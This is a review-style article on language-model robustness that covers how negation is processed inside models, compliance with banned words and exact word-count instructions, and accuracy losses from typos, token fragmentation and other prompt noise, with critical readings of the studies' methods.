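A language model processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from some tokens to others, and groups of neurons then adjust the result at each token. Yoon and colleagues ran the two versions of a question through Gemma 3 12B, copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked which copies moved the answer back toward the original.

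The researchers found that "not" first affects the model's representation of words like "the capital of". In the middle layers, its influence reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There, "not" shifts the model's state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where it had handled the negation correctly.

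In the later layers, some attention heads that normally retrieve the answer attend less to words such as "Spain", which makes "Madrid" less likely. Other heads promote the general category, here cities, and some neurons then raise the probability of particular cities, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever answer the model has to avoid, which explains why the model has trouble when the answer to avoid is one of those candidates.

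The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. In one important head, the share of attention on the words that lead to the original answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model fails mainly because it doesn't suppress the original answer enough. Their experiments on failed cases only partly support this. Removing what the selected heads contributed from the words that lead to the original answer corrected about 5% of the failures, while doubling the changes in the selected neurons corrected about 41%. Getting the model to prefer another answer seems to have mattered more than stopping those heads from retrieving the original one.

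Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *How Language Models Process Negation* that models react to "not" even when their answer is wrong. They gave six open models unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of two possible next words. The models gave the right word the higher probability in 92 to 97% of sentences without the negation, but in only 45 to 58% of sentences with it (guessing would give 50%).

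The researchers also measured what they call sensitivity. Let $y_+$ be the right word for the sentence without "not" and $y_-$ the right word for the sentence with it. A model is sensitive to the negation if

$$\frac{\Pr(y_- \mid \text{with "not"})}{\Pr(y_+ \mid \text{with "not"})} > \frac{\Pr(y_- \mid \text{without "not"})}{\Pr(y_+ \mid \text{without "not"})}$$

Suppose a model considers "bird" 20 times as likely as "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", and only twice as likely after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The model has responded to the negation but still gives "bird" the higher probability. By this measure, the models were sensitive to negation on 95 to 98% of the pairs. The measure is lenient because anything that lowers a model's confidence in "bird" shifts the odds in the same direction.

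Zhou and colleagues found better evidence by disabling attention from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. They argue that the middle layers process the negation correctly, and that later attention heads then override it by promoting words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". They chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, which somewhat inflates the gains, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. But the best layer was in the second half of every model, which supports their account.

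The two studies disagree about how a model arrives at a correct answer. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that suppresses the original answer and gives a default one instead. Zhou and colleagues think models mostly construct the opposite idea, so that "not a gas" leads to "solid". They had a language model judge the words that middle-layer attention promoted and suppressed most. It judged that the promoted words included some related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and that the suppressed words included some related to the original phrase in just over 30%. This comparison is biased towards construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

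The two studies may disagree largely because they used different sentences. A model can learn natural opposites for "not a gas", but "not the capital of Spain" fits every other city in the world. Both studies found that "not" changes what happens inside a model even when the answer is wrong, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the word had no effect.

Training can strengthen this response. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one of their six benchmarks to shift further from its original answer the more confident it had been. The model then repeated its original answer less often, down from 41.9% to 3.4% on that benchmark and from 53.1% to 15.0% on the other five, with almost no loss on general tests. Ordinary training on example answers reduced repetition by about as much, but the resulting model gave the same stock answer about 92% of the time within each category of the training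 benchmark. A test that only checks whether the answer changed would score the two models about equally, even though the second had mostly learned to give a stock answer whenever it saw a negation.

### "Should" and "should not" in moral dilemmas

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested negation in requests for advice, where a mistake could have consequences. The study gave 23 models 14 dilemmas and asked each model whether it agreed with a proposed decision. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily break into a store. The proposal in each dilemma had four versions, and the models answered each version 30 times, giving 39,975 usable decisions.

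Agreeing that the family should rob the store and disagreeing that they should not rob it both count as endorsing the robbery. A model with a stable opinion should therefore endorse it at the same rate in all four versions. The table uses the robbery as its example, but the rates are averages over all 14 dilemmas.

| Proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
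|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store…" | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| "They should not rob the store…" | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| "They should save their daughter even if…" | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| "They should not save their daughter if…" | 49% | 61% | 97% |

For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun subtracted the lowest of the four rates from the highest. The difference averaged 0.81 for the small open models and 0.36 for each of the two commercial groups. Commercial models differed greatly from one another, with 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference fell from 0.48 to 0.23 for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned first, and from 0.39 to 0.32 for Kimi K2.

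Elkins and Chun conclude that the open models respond to "rob the store" and ignore "not". In the table, the open models disagreed with "They should rob the store" 71% of the time. If they had ignored "not", they would have disagreed with "They should not rob the store" just as often, which the scoring would turn into an endorsement rate of 71%. The actual rate was 80%, so ignoring "not" could explain most of the result for this pair.

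A habit of answering "disagree" could also explain it. Over the four versions, the open models disagreed with about 76% of the proposals, compared with 61% for the US models and 53% for the Chinese ones. A model that always disagreed would score 0% on the first version and 100% on the second, regardless of the proposals' content. The group averages in the table can't separate this habit from missed negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a related audit, introduces a measure that separates models that miss the negation from models that tend to agree with everything.

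Ignoring "not" does not explain the last row. The open models agreed with "They should save their daughter even if…" 46% of the time. If they had ignored "not" in the negated version, its endorsement rate would have been about 54%, but it was 97%. They probably responded to "not" at the beginning of the sentence, rejected the idea that parents should not save their daughter, and gave too little weight to the condition about robbery.

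The scoring also assumes that "should" and "should not" are exact opposites. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently disagree with both. That view is implausible for robbery but reasonable for some other dilemmas, such as whether to give up income for one's values.

Elkins and Chun attribute the gap between the groups to the effort companies put into training commercial models, rather than to size. But all eight open models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and size. The large gap on "should not" is still a good reason to test a small model with both wordings before relying on its advice.

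### Forbidding a word

Yoon and colleagues found that confident answers were harder to change. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured a similar effect for instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'". Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer, and first measured the probability $P_0$ that the model would give the expected word without any ban. He then banned the word and collected 16 answers to each prompt. The curve that best fits the results is

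$$\Pr(\text{forbidden word}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

This gives a 5% chance of breaking the ban when the model would almost never have used the word without it, and about 45% when it would almost certainly have used the word. The observed rates were similar, at 5% for prompts with $P_0$ below 0.2 and 44% for those with $P_0$ of at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

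A common explanation for these failures is that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana found that the ban had this effect in 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. In another 40% of the failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not enough to stop the model from using it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in about 90% of both the failures and the successes, so this pattern of attention can't be the cause of the failures.

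Rana suggests writing bans without naming the word, for example by telling the model not to mention any cities. He hasn't tested this, and it probably wouldn't help in cases where the ban had some effect but was too weak.

The prompts also forced the model to either give a wrong answer or break the ban. It had to complete a sentence like "The capital of France is" with exactly one English word, and the ban ruled out the only correct one. People usually forbid a word in longer pieces of writing, where a writer can rephrase, so such bans probably fail less than 44% of the time in practice. Rana studied only one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

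### Asking for an exact number of words

The experiments so far used negation to change the task. An instruction with a negation can also mean exactly the same as a positive one. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and worded the requirement in different ways. Each model answered every version of the 100 questions three times. A program counted the words, so judging the answers required no interpretation.

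Eleven models complied with the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words" 49.5% of the time on average, but with "Avoid using any number of words other than N" only 28.9% of the time. Chance variation between runs can't explain the drop, because a second run of the plain instruction gave 49.2%. The main results leave out two Gemini models whose saved replies almost never complied.

Zhan and colleagues also tried two longer positive instructions on nine of the models. One was somewhat wordier and lowered compliance by 6.7 points. The other put the number at the very end and lowered compliance by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the "avoid" wording, which lowered it by 21.1 points in the same models. The researchers conclude that length, the position of the number and sentence structure all contribute to the drop, along with negation.

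The table lists all the alternative wordings by how much they changed compliance compared with the plain instruction.

| Wording | Change in points |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | +0.7 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | −2.6 |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | −6.7 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | −8.6 |
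| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | −10.4 |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | −12.2 |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words." | −15.2 |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | −18.2 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | −20.5 |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N." | −23.9 |
| "Use no word count except N." | −30.5 |

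In this order, the wordings fall into groups that Zhan and colleagues don't discuss. The three with the smallest losses contain "exactly N words", the next four contain "N words" without "exactly", and the last four end with the number alone. The instructions in the first and fifth rows both begin with "Do not" and have nine words, with the number as the eighth. Compliance was 50.1% with the first and 39.0% with the fifth, even though the first is also a double negative, which ought to make it harder.

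The models may therefore depend on a familiar phrase more than on the logic of the sentence. "Exactly eight words" is a common way to set a length, and a model could follow it without working out what "do not fail to" adds. This pattern comes from only a small number of wordings, and the groups differ in other ways too. A proper test would vary only the phrase.

The instructions were clear to people. Five annotators judged whether each wording required exactly N words, and every wording got at least 90% agreement. All five agreed about the plain instruction and about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models did 12.2 points worse with the second wording than with the first. The wording also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with that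 wording.

"Avoid" did not always lower compliance. When Zhan and colleagues asked six models for data in JSON, a strict text format that programs can read, compliance rose from 13.1% with the positive instruction to 20.6% with the "avoid" version. Most replies to each version weren't valid JSON, so we can learn little from this result about how the models understood the request.

Outside the counting task, "avoid" had its largest effect when models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance among six models fell from 77.4% with the positive instruction to 44.3% with the "avoid" version. The models rarely used the keyword more than once. Across all seven models tested, the share of replies that left it out rose from 22.8% to 58.9%, probably because some models treated the instruction to avoid any other number of uses as an instruction to avoid the word.

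## Misspelling words

Typos lower a model's accuracy, sometimes by a lot, even though they normally don't change the meaning of the text. Many general robustness tests include them, some with medical and legal questions, but only a few experiments try to explain the loss. In arithmetic, part of the explanation is that a typo in a number changes the question.

### How a typo breaks up a word

Fragmentation occurs when a misspelled word splits into more tokens, and usually rarer ones, than the correct spelling does. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". A person can still see "young" in the misspelling, but the model has to infer the intended word from a common pronoun and a fragment of another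 word.

Some typos cause no fragmentation. "Form" typed for "from" is an ordinary word, and 61 typed for 16 is an ordinary number.

### Keyboard slips, swapped letters and fillers

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered questions in three ways. A keyboard slip replaces a character with one from a neighbouring key ("expkains"), a swap exchanges two adjacent characters ("meltde"), and a filler adds "um" or "you know" without changing the other words. The researchers altered 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the words, with one wrong character or one swap in each misspelled word. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ, HellaSwag and PIQA. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

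The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B with 10% of words altered.

| Benchmark | Unaltered | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| PIQA | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
| HellaSwag | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 87.3% |

With 30% of words misspelled, Qwen's score on GSM8K fell to 19.1%, and all four models scored at or near chance on PIQA. Adding filler words made almost no difference at any rate tested, so a slightly longer prompt doesn't explain these low scores.

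It is surprising that scores fell to chance when a person could still read the text. Zhu and colleagues don't mention exempting the labels of the answer options from misspelling. If a typo could turn the label "A" into "S", that would explain part of the loss on multiple-choice questions, much as deleting option letters lowered some scores in *CAVEWOMAN*.

The researchers' conclusion that multi-step reasoning suffers most holds for swaps, but not for slips at every rate. With slips in 10% of words, the four models lost more on PIQA (16 points on average) than on GSM8K (13). At higher rates, GSM8K scores do fall furthest, partly because a model that guesses still gets half of PIQA right but almost none of GSM8K.

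GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy, and it lost more when it reasoned before answering.

| GPT-5.4 | Unaltered | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, four benchmarks | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning, four benchmarks | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| No reasoning, GSM8K only | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| Reasoning, GSM8K only | 96% | 87% | 73% |

Zhu and colleagues say that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they used only 100 questions per benchmark. The gap between 81.5% and 75.8% is 23 questions out of 400, close to what chance could produce. The effect also varied by benchmark. Keyboard slips lowered the HellaSwag score by 23 points with reasoning and 6 without, but lowered the PIQA score by 8 points with reasoning and 16 without. Samples this small can even make typos appear to help. GPT-4o's score on GSM8K rose from 42% to 50% with slips when it had to answer directly.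 The results are decent evidence that reasoning doesn't protect a model from typos, but weak evidence that it makes the damage worse.

### Typos in numbers

Which words are misspelled matters more than how many. Zhu and colleagues studied 237 cases in which one of the four open models had solved a GSM8K problem and was then given it again with characters swapped in 10% of the words. The model got the second version wrong in 77% of cases where a swap affected a number, compared with 33% of the others. Once they accounted for whether a number was affected, neither the share of altered tokens nor the model's attention to them helped predict a wrong answer.

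On a version of GSM8K with an irrelevant sentence added to each problem, swapping letters in the text needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. Swapping letters in an equally long stretch of irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

But corrupting a number changes the meaning of the problem. If Janet's ducks lay 61 eggs a day instead of 16, she sells 54 of them and makes $108 instead of $18. A model that answers $108 has read the altered problem correctly, but the experiment marks it wrong. Zhu and colleagues define their edits as preserving the intended meaning, although they also point out that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that nobody could recover the original from the text. These cases can't show that a model is bad at reading misspelled words.

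Numbers probably also explain why swaps did much more damage than slips on GSM8K. Averaged over the four open models, both kinds of typo lowered scores by about 13 points on the other three benchmarks. On GSM8K, slips again lowered scores by 13 points, but swaps lowered them by 24. The contrast is sharper in stronger models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points to swaps on GSM8K and an average of less than 2 on the other benchmarks. It seems to read words with swapped letters quite well, but it can't recover 16 from 61. Slips would do less harm if the table of neighbouring keys covered only letters, leaving numbers intact, but the researchers don't say whether it did.

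The 33% figure better reflects the effect of misspelling itself, and it is still high. Some of it may be ordinary instability, since the analysis includes only problems the model first got right and has no comparable figure for fillers.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added typos to text in 12 languages but left numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words. To imitate real typing, they put more errors in long words and swapped two letters only if they are typed with different hands. English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random typos.

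With typos in 70% of the words, the average maths score of three small Qwen3 models still fell from around 40% to around 27%. Spelling does affect accuracy, then, but this drop is much smaller than the one Zhu and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-9B, from 84.5% to 19.1% with fewer than half as many typos. The models and languages differ, so numbers may not account for the whole difference. In English, with 10% of words misspelled, average scores over all tasks fell by 3.5 points for Qwen and 1.7 for OLMo, and rose by 1.1 for Gemma.

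### Do fragments draw attention away?

Zhu and colleagues propose that the fragments carry the wrong content, as "you" and "neg" do, and also draw attention away from the words the answer depends on.

Misspelling words modestly increases the attention they receive. In one experiment, misspelled words received 12.1% of the model's attention, compared with 7.9% when the same words were spelled correctly. In the paper's example problem, fragments of misspelled words took 67% of the attention in a few middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. That is far from typical, since the model's average over all layers was 7.7% when 10% of words were misspelled.

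To separate the effect of fragmentation from that of length, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 500 GSM8K problems in five versions. It scored 69.4% on the originals, 68.6% with fillers, 66.2% when the prompts were padded with neutral words to the length of the misspelled ones, 64.2% with slips and 68.2% with swaps. They conclude that fragmentation causes the loss, because slips did worse than padding of the same length. But the difference is two points, or ten problems, and swaps, which fragmented words just as much, did better than the padding. The researchers acknowledge that the swaps don't fit this explanation.

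Accuracy hardly fell in this experiment, so there was little loss to explain. The table shows the accuracy losses for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K reported in different parts of the same paper, with 10% of words altered in each case.

| Experiment | Problems | Loss from slips | Loss from swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000 | 18.0 points | 27.8 points |
| Length-matched controls | 500 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
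| Spell-checking and other repairs | 100 | 16 | 14 |
| Replacing the content of fragments | 100 | 38 | not tested |
| Restoring attention and content | 100 | not tested | 34 |

The researchers note that their repair experiments used different problems and prompt templates. The choice of problems alone can't explain a range from 1.2 to 34 points, so the template or the program that added the typos must matter a lot.

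The paper's main evidence on fragmentation comes from 4,160 cases across all four benchmarks. The more the typos fragmented a prompt, the more likely a right answer was to become wrong. But these cases combine noise rates from 5 to 30%, so prompts with more fragments also have more altered words and, in GSM8K, more altered numbers.

The restoration experiment tests the two kinds of damage separately. The researchers ran each GSM8K problem with and without swaps, and then copied the attention pattern, the token content or both from the clean run into the misspelled one. They measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

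$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{typos}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{typos}}}$$

| Copied from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Clean attention made results worse in every model, though for Mistral this could be chance. Clean content clearly helped only Llama, and using both clearly helped three of the four models. Zhu and colleagues infer that attention is useful only when it points at intact content. For example, a model that attends to the right place but reads 61 there will still use the wrong number.

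Copying both should in principle reproduce the clean run and restore all the lost accuracy. It restored at most 71%, and Qwen did no better than before. The two versions of a prompt have different numbers of tokens, so their positions can be matched only approximately, and the copying itself probably does some harm. Part of the harm from copying attention alone could have the same cause.

A simpler test supports the view that models need the fragments. When the researchers weakened attention to tokens with unusual internal representations, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. If the fragments were only a distraction, accuracy should have risen.

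### Homophones and scanning errors

If fragmentation reduces accuracy, errors that cause more of it should reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two other kinds of error: replacing words with others that sound the same, as speech recognition does, and confusing characters that look alike, as scanning software does. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens per 100 original ones in the GSM8K problems.

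| Error | Words altered | Fragmentation | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 88% | 95% |
| Homophones | 10% | 0 | 91% | 93% |
| Keyboard slips | 10% | 3.5 | 89% | 90% |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 4.8 | 89% | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 6.1 | 89% | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 15.4 | 91% | 93% |

The heavier scanning errors caused three times as much fragmentation as swaps but lowered scores by 2 points, compared with 16 for swaps. The researchers conclude that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for the damage. They suggest that scanning errors produce fragments the model has often seen before, but they didn't measure how familiar the fragments were.

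Corrupted numbers would explain the same results more simply. Homophones seldom affect digits, and a scanning error that turns "10" into "1O" leaves the number readable. Only a swap reliably turns a number into another plausible one. On BoolQ, where numbers matter less, none of the errors lowered this larger model's accuracy.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the homophone result some support. People type Japanese by sound, and software converts the sounds into characters, so choosing the wrong candidate can turn "participation" into "oxidation" (both are pronounced *sanka*). Such errors had little effect on the 11 models tested, while swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered accuracy. But the homophones came from a prepared list, and many questions may have contained few or none of those words.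 A swapped letter can also do more damage in Japanese than in English, because the software converts the mistyped sounds into unrelated characters.

### Correct spelling in unusual tokens

Researchers can also test the effect of fragmentation without typos. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way, but other tokens in its vocabulary can often form the same characters. For example, the model can be given "probable" as "prob" and "able". The text stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the split.

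Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, re-split whole prompts into tokens at random and tested three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Even with every word split into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

Their benchmarks include all four from the main comparison by Zhu and colleagues, and Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies. The table compares that model's losses, in points, across the two studies.

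| Change to the prompt | GSM8K | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-splitting, spelling intact | −11.7 | −19.2 | −12.6 | −14.2 |
| Single characters, spelling intact | −16.0 | −17.2 | −18.4 | −23.4 |
| Keyboard slips in 10% of words | −18.0 | −11.1 | −17.2 | −12.0 |
| Swapped letters in 10% of words | −27.8 | −8.2 | −12.8 | −13.9 |

Re-splitting did more harm than the typos on BoolQ and roughly as much on PIQA and HellaSwag, so fragmentation could account for most or all of the typo effect on these three benchmarks. On GSM8K, typos in a tenth of the words did more harm than splitting every word into letters while leaving the numbers intact. The two studies used different prompts, and Llama's normal GSM8K score was 82.0% in one and 69.8% in the other, but fragmentation alone is still very unlikely to explain the loss on maths.

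Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared re-splitting and typos within one study. They made many versions of each problem at several rates of alteration, and had OLMo-2 7B answer each version once. If *c* of the *n* answers to a problem are right, the chance that *k* of them, picked at random, include at least one right answer is

$$\text{pass}(k) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

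On HumanEval, the model did better with typos than with correctly spelled but re-split text for every value of *k*. The results on GSM8K were broadly similar. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos prompt a wider variety of solutions because they change the visible text. The typos may also have done less damage. On HumanEval they affected only the description of the task, whereas re-splitting could also affect the code. On GSM8K both affected the whole question, but the typos changed only letters and left every number intact. OLMo-2 also handles re-splitting much worse than the other two models that Zheng and colleagues tested, so typos might not have the same advantage with Qwen or Llama.

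Models can recover most of a text from unusual tokens. When Jain and colleagues showed OLMo-2 a re-split passage followed by the normal version, its average surprise on the latter was 0.06 nats (a unit of information) per token, compared with about 2.5 without the re-split copy. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models given single characters rebuild the whole word internally. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the early layers impaired this recovery and lowered task performance. Impaired recovery may also explain why weakening attention to unusual tokens did so much harm in the typo experiment.

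Models seem to treat correctly spelled text as misspelled when it is split into tokens in an unusual way. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning responded to such text with misspellings of their own, in replies beginning "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction-tuned models replied in normal English.

### Scrambled letters

People can often read a word with its inner letters scrambled if the first and last stay in place, and they use the rest of the sentence when the word alone isn't enough. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tested whether Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters do the same. They scrambled between a quarter and all of a word's inner letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores.

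In each layer, they compared the model's internal representation of the original word, $x_o$, with its representation of the last token of the scrambled word, $x_s$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_o \cdot x_s}{\lVert x_o \rVert \, \lVert x_s \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. By the final layer, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled scored close to 1, while fully scrambled words scored about 0.5. Removing the context made almost no difference, however badly the word was scrambled. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models rely mainly on the form of the word and, unlike people, don't use context to compensate when the form is unclear. They also found attention heads that link the pieces of a word, and more of these heads became active as the scrambling got worse.

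The choice of words favours this conclusion, because all of them had at least ten letters and few long words can be mistaken for one another. Llama also reads from left to right, so when it reaches the scrambled word it can't yet use the words that follow. It might still work out the meaning later in the sentence, so a low score doesn't show that it will get the task wrong.

Context matters more for short words such as "from" and "form", which have the same first and last letters and the same middle letters in a different order. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found only 1,372 such words among about 1.1 million distinct words in a large collection of British texts. When they removed one of these words from a sentence, BERT chose the right word from the possible originals 96.6% of the time. The sentences had no other errors, so this shows that context usually contains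 enough information to identify the word, but not that a model reading scrambled text would use it. The confusable words include "there" and "three", and "three" is often a key word in a task.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that handle typos. They gave models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), using only items that each model got right without typos. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition.

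A neuron might respond to the extra tokens rather than to the misspelling. The researchers therefore made a control version with the correct spelling but the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung" for "young". They scored each neuron by how much more active it was with typos than with either correct version:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{typo}} - \max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s_{\text{split}})$$

The "typo neurons" were the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. All the models had many of them in the middle layers, where a model combines information from the whole context. Gemma also had many in its early layers, and Llama and Qwen had many in their late layers.

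The typo neurons do matter, but apparently for reading in general rather than just for misspelled words. Switching them off in the smallest Gemma model lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, and on correctly spelled ones from 100% to 84%. In the 9-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by 3 points with typos and 7 without. Switching off randomly chosen neurons did little harm.

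The evidence for specialised attention heads is even weaker. In the largest Gemma, switching off the "typo heads" cut accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads cut it to 33%. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish parts of the model that repair a typo from parts that the typo has disrupted.

### Attempted repairs

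The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before the model answers. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways to do this, with 100 questions in each test. They report the results as percentages of the lost accuracy, which look large when the loss is small, so the table converts them to points of accuracy.

| Repair | BoolQ, slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
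| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| "Noise-aware" prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B corrects the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B corrects the text first | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spell-checker changed the result by at most four questions in either direction, so it had no clear effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute its losses to swaps that led it to choose the wrong dictionary word. Such a mistake can be worse than the original typo because it changes the meaning without looking like an error.

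When the smaller Llama corrected its own input, its BoolQ score on text with slips fell from 73% to 13%. The researchers say this happened because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. That can't be the whole reason, because 13% is far below chance. As with the lowest BoolQ scores in *CAVEWOMAN*, most of the replies probably contained no usable answer.

They also built a more careful system that first detects misspelled words and then looks for the nearest dictionary word. It detected misspellings fairly well, but it restored the original word only 67 to 70% of the time and also changed words that were correct. It produced no reliable gain for any of four models on either benchmark.

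Even a perfect spell-checker would not correct an incorrect number in a phrase like "61 eggs", because nothing about the phrase looks wrong. Supplying the original tokens necessarily restored accuracy completely, because it gave the model the original prompt.

### Typos in the instruction itself

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about misspelled instructions, because the typos were in the material the model was given to work on. Zhao and colleagues kept typos out of the instruction to avoid changing the task. Mibayashi and Ohshima misspelled only the question, not the rest of the prompt.

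*Textraction* (2026) describes an exception outside chat models, a system that extracts sounds from a recording according to a written request. Misspelling every instruction word, such as "keep", "remove" or "isolate" (an average of 2.2 words per prompt), lowered the quality of the extracted sound by 6.4 to 7.2 decibels, about as much as misspelling a random half of all the longer words. In 12.9% of cases, the system returned the opposite of what the user had asked for because it could no longer distinguish "keep" from "remove".

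## Several kinds of noise compared on benchmarks, patient messages and legal questions

Most experiments on typos and deleted words use their own questions, models and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell which kind of noise does more harm. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of edit to the same questions. *PromptRobust* (2023), a similar earlier benchmark, reported performance drops of roughly 20 to 33% from typos and grammatical errors, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026).

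### Fifteen edits to the same questions

The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks on general knowledge, science, logic, mathematics and common misconceptions. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 (the August 2025 version, set to reason as little as possible) and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families.

The edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits introduce typos, delete stop words, split or merge words, or insert extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrases are GPT-4o's rewordings of each question.

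The table shows the largest drop, in percentage points, that any edit in each group caused when the prompt had no worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy, unedited | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
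| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Judged by the worst result in each group, word-level edits hurt Opus 4.5 about 17 times as much as paraphrases. But the word-level group had more chances to produce a bad result, because it has six edits and the others have three. Averaged over all the edits in a group, Opus still lost far more to word-level edits (3.2 points) than to paraphrases (0.1). For GPT-5, the averages are 5.5 and 5.0, so the difference nearly disappears.

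The paraphrases may also be easier to read than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o standardises the language of a question, or that models do better with model-written text. Three of the Llama results support this, since Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with every kind of paraphrase than with the original wording.

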